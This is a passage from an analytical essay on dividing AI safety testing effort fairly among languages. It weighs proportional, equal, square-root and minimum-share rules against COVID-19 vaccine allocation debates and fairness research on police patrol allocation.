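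Reporting only one kind of error can also make the worst-served language look the best served. Sabadin and colleagues, who run or advise a company that develops harm-detection systems, found this with three of the moderation models they tested. In Hindi written in Latin letters, all three wrongly flagged fewer harmless messages than in any other language, but they also missed more of the hateful messages that contained no slurs or insults (between 40% and 77%). In Arabic, one of the three made both kinds of error unusually often, wrongly flagging 69% of harmless messages and missing 16% of hateful ones.

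A developer can correct a harm total by having native speakers check a random sample of the judge's verdicts in each language, including answers the judge marked safe. The developer can then estimate how much harm the judge misses and how much it reports wrongly. These checks take some of the same scarce skilled time as red-teaming, but without them a developer cannot tell a language in which the model is safe from one in which nobody notices its failures.

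### The cost on each measure

The table gives the best division of the six units of effort under each measure, rounded to one decimal place, and the price of fairness of proportional shares.

| Measure of harm | Best split (large, medium, small) | Price of proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, all counted equally | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 13% |
| Average failure rate, with each language counted equally | 1.2, 1.9, 3.0 | 34% |
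| Severity, if failures are three times as serious in the large language | 2.7, 1.6, 1.6 | 5% |
| Severity, if failures are three times as serious in the small language | 1.6, 1.6, 2.7 | 28% |
| Misuse by attackers who choose the weakest language | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 48% |
| Harm to each user in the worst-off group | 1.2, 1.9, 3.0 | 52% |
| Priority to users who suffer the most harm (squared harm) | 1.6, 1.9, 2.5 | 20% |
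| Priority to users of the large language (harm counts four times) | 2.9, 1.5, 1.5 | 3% |
| Harmful answers plus over-refusal | 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 | 17% |

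## Is a fairer share worth a higher total, and which rules keep the cost low?

The closest precedent for dividing safety testing among languages is the dispute over how to divide the first COVID-19 vaccine doses among countries. Health bodies had to decide this in 2020, before any vaccine was ready. Some experts wanted to share the doses by population, and others wanted to send them wherever they would prevent the most harm.

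### Vaccines by population or by need

COVAX was a scheme for countries to buy vaccines together. Under WHO's plan (2020), every country would first get doses for 3% of its people, roughly enough for health and social care workers, and then more until it could cover 20%. Countries at higher risk would receive doses faster only after that. WHO's reasons were mostly practical. Nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive or where the virus would be spreading by then, and with fixed shares, countries knew what to expect and had a reason to join. WHO left death rates out of even the later, risk-based phase because countries recorded them too inconsistently.

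Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) objected that dividing doses by population "mistakenly assumes that equality requires treating differently situated countries identically". They argued that it would be unethical to divide HIV drugs by population instead of by the burden of HIV. They proposed sending the first doses to the countries where each dose would save the most years of life. Later phases would add poverty and lost national income as criteria, and then transmission rates. WHO's own ethics advisers had also ranked the best outcome for ending the pandemic first and the greatest need second, and had listed population shares as only one of several options that could count as fair.

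Supporters of population shares pointed out that anyone can check a head count, and that countries can't inflate it as they might outbreak reports. Emanuel and colleagues replied that governments would be unlikely to exaggerate an outbreak while trying to reassure visitors and investors. They added that a simple measure is useless if it doesn't measure what matters.

It was also uncertain whether rich countries would take part. WHO's chief scientist warned that with a very idealistic model "you may be left with nothing". In *Covax must go beyond proportional allocation of covid vaccines*, Herzog, Norheim and colleagues (2021) doubted that a guarantee of doses for 20% of their population would attract countries already buying far more doses directly from manufacturers. They seem to have been right that the guarantee mattered little. According to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage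 by Mid-2022*, COVAX had allocated only 730 million doses by the time the world had given about 8 billion.

### What population shares cost in the vaccine models

In *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* (2021), Hogan, Winskill and colleagues estimated how many deaths the two billion vaccine doses planned for 2021 would prevent if divided in different ways.

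| Division among countries | Priority within each country | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people fully vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Best division found | Ages chosen to prevent the most deaths | 143 |
| In proportion to people aged 65 and over | Oldest first | 125 |
| In proportion to population | Oldest first | 120 |
| In proportion to population | All ages alike | 59 |
| Low- and lower-middle-income countries first | All ages alike | 53 |
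| High-income countries first | All ages alike | 46 |

When each country vaccinated its oldest people first, dividing vaccine among countries by population had a price of fairness of about 16%. Part of that loss came from which ages the best plan vaccinated, so the division among countries accounted for less than 16%. The order of vaccination within each country mattered much more, since vaccinating all ages alike halved the benefit.

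The division that would have prevented the most deaths gave a third of the doses to high-income countries, which have only 16% of the world's people, mainly because their populations are older. Preventing the most deaths would therefore not have meant helping the poorest countries most. When Hogan and colleagues counted years of life instead of deaths, the low-income countries' share rose from 6% to 26%, but the high-income countries still got a third. *Combatting Covid-19* objects to any such weighting by age. It defends the equal value of lives and calls Emanuel and colleagues' proposal unethically selective.

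Researchers disagree about how well a plan based on need works when planners are mistaken. Joshi and colleagues thought allocating by population share was safer when planners know little. *Optimal spatial evaluation of a pro rata vaccine distribution rule for COVID-19* (Castonguay, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023) found that the optimal plan generally still did better than population shares, even when planners were wrong about how long immunity lasts or whether people obey travel restrictions. The study also penalized the optimal plan for departing from population shares, to represent the extra work. Much of the disagreement is explained by starting conditions, since Castonguay and colleagues' two regions began with unequal infection levels, while Joshi and colleagues' populations usually began alike.

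### Do the practical defences carry over to testing?

The HIV comparison applies well to a developer that has already measured its failure rates. If it knows its model fails six times as often in one language as in another and still divides testing by number of users, it is ignoring need in the way Emanuel and colleagues criticised. A developer entering twenty new languages is closer to WHO's position in 2020.

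Outsiders could verify that testing was divided among languages in proportion to their speakers, but not in proportion to a developer's users. Anyone can look up how many people speak Bengali, but only the developer knows how many of its users write in it.

To get more vaccine, countries might have exaggerated their need, but a developer that finds testing in some languages slow and expensive has a reason to understate the need there. It can do so just by not looking for it. A fixed share for each language removes that option, which is probably the best practical argument for one.

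A single developer can decide alone how to divide its testing, but members of a shared programme have to agree. To divide the work by expected harm, the governments behind the AI safety institutes' joint exercise would have had to agree on whose language carried the most risk. Using similar prompt sets for nearly every language avoided that argument.

### Can one person's claim outweigh a total?

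Some philosophers deny that the lowest total is the right goal. John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In a total, other people's gains can cancel out one person's loss, although nobody experiences both. T. M. Scanlon later described a man trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon argued that the rescuers should free him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

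In the three-language example with six units of effort, this way of thinking supports accepting some increase in total harm. Switching from equal shares of effort to equal remaining harm per user raises total harm from 24.4 to 31.0 units. But each user of the small language gains 0.5 units of protection, while each user of the large language loses only 0.17, so no one who loses from the switch has as strong a complaint as those who gain would have had without it.

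The same reasoning counts heavily against proportional shares. Compared with equal shares, they expose each user of the small language to 2.5 more units of harm to spare each user of the large language 0.11. Defending the higher total harm under proportional shares therefore requires a different argument, such as a right to an equal part of the resource itself.

That right makes sense for vaccines. *Exploring the ethics of genetic prioritisation for COVID-19 vaccines* notes that an approach based purely on equality would allocate doses by lottery. Giving each country doses in proportion to its population, then choosing recipients at random, would have the same effect because everyone in the world would have the same chance of a dose. But countries vaccinated priority groups first, and *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* argues that combining population shares with priority groups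 neither put need first nor treated equal people equally. A country with few old people could use its fixed share to vaccinate healthy adults while old people elsewhere were still waiting.

Testing has no equivalent of the lottery. A repair protects everyone who uses the language, so equal testing hours per user do not give users equal chances of protection.

Comparing complaints one by one is also open to a serious objection. Before a chatbot goes wrong, each user faces only a small risk, though it is largest for users of the small language. Afterwards, someone whom a chatbot has coached towards self-harm has the same complaint in any language, and the least-harm allocation leaves the fewest such people. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's complaint is about the risk or the result. If it is about the result, much of the case for accepting higher total harm disappears.

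### Equality that helps nobody

A rule that demands equality can be satisfied by making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) found an example in a simulation of police patrols. Under one strict fairness rule, 200 officers discovered no more crimes than 100. Officers can't be split between districts, and no way of placing the extra ones kept the districts equal enough, so the plan left them idle.

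The same thing could happen in testing when testers are scarce. Suppose a developer can find testers for only 0.3 units of effort in the small language, half its proportional share. To keep strict proportions, the developer would have to cut the large language to 1.8 units and the medium-sized one to 0.9, leaving three units of the budget unused. In that case, 78.8 units of harm would remain. If the other two languages keep their full shares, 56.0 units remain, and the small language is no worse off.

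An egalitarian can answer that equality is only one value among several and can be outweighed by the others. A simpler answer for a developer is to choose a rule that never requires waste, such as a guaranteed minimum for each language. Under that rule, any testing effort taken from one language is used in another.

### When effort follows past effort

A developer can calculate the least-harm allocation only if it knows its failure rates, which it learns by testing. If it allocates hours by the number of faults found, it can perpetuate an earlier imbalance. Suppose a developer has spent 900 hours on one language and 100 on another, and finds one fault for every ten hours in each. It finds 90 faults in the first and 10 in the second. If it divides the next 1,000 hours according to these counts, it will spend 900 and 100 again, and the pattern will repeat for as long as the yields stay the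 same. Dividing the counts by the hours spent would show that the fault rate is the same in both languages, but the developer can't calculate a rate for a language it hasn't tested.

Elzayn and colleagues studied this feedback in policing, where a force records crimes only in the districts it sends officers to. In their main model, each officer catches one crime a day if there is one left to catch. A district with 20 officers and 30 crimes records 20, and the force learns only that there were at least 20. A plan is fair if a crime has nearly the same chance of being discovered in every district.

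The researchers proved that, without assumptions about how crime varies from day to day, a force can guarantee a fair plan only by sending each district in turn at least half as many officers as it has people, for many days. If the force can assume that daily crime follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), a much simpler method works. Each day it divides officers fairly according to its current estimates, records what they find and updates the estimates. If the calculation would give some district no officers, the force instead repeats the previous day's division, because without officers there, it would get no new data to correct a wrong estimate.

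They tested the method on ten years of reported crimes in 21 Philadelphia districts. With 500 simulated officers, it reached a nearly optimal fair division well before the end of 2,000 days. It still underestimated crime in every district, but the proportions between districts were right, which was enough to divide the officers well. Similarly, a developer can divide its testing well if it knows only that its model does about three times as badly in one language as in another.

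The measured price of fairness was low. With 400 officers, there was no loss as long as the chances of discovery could differ by four percentage points. With 50 officers, a tolerance of ten points was enough, but that tolerance hardly restricts the plan, because Philadelphia averaged 564 reported incidents a day and 50 officers could catch only 9% of them. The measured price is also low because the model assumes that an officer is certain to find a crime wherever any remain, so moving one from a busy district to a quiet one often doesn't reduce the total number found.

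In their other model, officers stop people at random. A fair plan must divide officers in proportion to population, and the loss can be as large as 1 − w, where w is the population share of the group with the most crime per person. Proportional allocation with constant returns has the same worst case. If the chances of discovery may differ by α, the limit on the loss falls only to (1 − α)(1 − w). When that group is 10% of the population and α is ten percentage points, the limit is still 81%.

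Safety testing has elements of both models. A reviewer who reads a random sample of conversations is like the officers who stop people at random. Proportional shares give every harmful conversation the same chance of being in that sample. A skilled red-teamer instead targets likely weak points. Population shares are therefore easier to defend for monitoring a chatbot in use than for red-teaming it before release.

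### Rules that need no failure rates

Two compromises avoid the worst results without knowing failure rates. One gives every language a minimum amount of testing and divides the rest in proportion to users. The other divides testing in proportion to the square root of the number of users, so a language with 100 times as many users gets ten times as much testing. This square-root rule is Blasi and colleagues' formula with τ = 0.5, and DiagAnchor can apply the same weights to test questions.

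The table shows the harm left after testing in the three-language example in three situations. In the first, harm per user before testing is 1 unit in the large language, 2 in the medium-sized one and 6 in the small one. In the second, it is 1 unit in all three languages. In the third, it is 1.8 units in the large language and 1 in each of the other two. A fix in one language doesn't carry over to the others.

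| Rule | Effort (large, medium, small) | Small language worst | All equal | Large language worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to users | 3.6, 1.8, 0.6 | 44.5 | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| One unit each, the rest by users | 2.8, 1.9, 1.3 | 29.0 | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| Square root of users | 2.8, 2.0, 1.2 | 30.4 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| Equal | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 24.4 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Best possible | Varies | 24.4 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

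The minimum is at most 19% above the best division and the square-root rule at most 25%, compared with up to 83% for proportional shares and 55% for equal shares. Either rule loses at most 4% of the benefit.

These rules do well because the first hours of testing in a neglected language reduce harm so much. In the first situation, raising the small language's testing from 0.6 to 1.3 units of effort cuts its harm from 32.9 to 16.4 units. The large language gives up 0.8 units of effort, and its harm rises only from 1.6 to 3.6 units.

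How high to set the minimum depends on which mistake the developer fears more. A minimum of 1.5 units leaves 25.5, 11.6 and 16.0 units of harm in the three situations. That is less harm than a minimum of one unit leaves if the small language is worst, and more harm otherwise. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off users would choose the higher minimum.

With many languages, a guaranteed minimum for each can be too small to be useful. Suppose a developer divides half of 6,000 hours equally among India's 22 scheduled languages and English, and the other half by number of speakers. Compared with dividing all the hours by number of speakers, Bodo would get about 133 hours instead of six, and Hindi about 1,455 instead of 2,650. If there were 100 languages, the equal half would provide only 30 hours each, which might be enough for a short evaluation but probably not for serious red-teaming.

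### Testing every language first

A developer can do better than any fixed rule by testing in rounds. It starts with a little testing in every language, estimates the harm that remains in each, and then puts the next hours of testing where the estimate is highest. As in Elzayn and colleagues' method, every language should keep getting some testing, because otherwise the developer would never notice a change there.

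Suppose the model has 10 faults in the large language, 20 in the medium-sized one and 60 in the small one, each equally harmful to a user. Half a unit of testing in each language finds about 4, 8 and 24 of them. Multiplying these counts by the languages' shares of every hundred users (60, 30 and 10) gives 240 for each, so the developer should keep dividing its effort equally. If it used the raw counts, it would send far too much testing to the small language. Such small counts are unreliable, but in this example, dividing the testing by an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three still leaves far less harm than proportional shares.

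The first round does not increase total harm as long as it gives no language more testing than the best division would have. It becomes wasteful when the best division would leave out many languages. A developer could then test those languages in turn, a few with each new model. Donahue and Kleinberg raise a similar idea, that when people need a resource repeatedly, it might be fairer to favour those who have waited longest.

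### The cost of starting in a small language

Before testing in a new language can find any faults, the developer has to recruit and train native speakers, check the translated prompts and compare any automated grader with human judgement. This work takes about as long for a small language as for a large one, and qualified people may be harder to find for the small one.

Suppose it uses up half a unit of effort in the small language, in the situation where that language is worst. Under proportional shares, only 0.1 of the language's 0.6 units would then go into testing, and 65.8 units of harm would remain in total. Ignoring the small language and dividing all the effort between the other two would leave 66.0, only 0.2 more. A minimum of one unit of effort for each language would leave 39.6 units of harm, and equal shares would leave 29.6.

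Total harm can also be lowest when one group gets no testing, because starting to test in a language takes resources. Suppose harm per user before testing is the same in every language, and starting in the small one takes a full unit of testing. The developer then minimizes total harm, at 14.2 units, by not testing the small language at all. Testing it raises the total to 14.8 units. Its users would face about 0.5 units of harm each instead of 1, while users of the large language would face 0.08 instead of 0.04. Someone who believes that every user has a claim to some protection could accept the 4% higher total.

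The conflict may disappear over a longer period, because much of the start-up work doesn't have to be repeated. If the same testers stay on for three successive models, the start-up work falls to a third of a unit per model. Testing the small language then leaves 11.9 units of harm instead of 14.2, so including it also gives the lower total.
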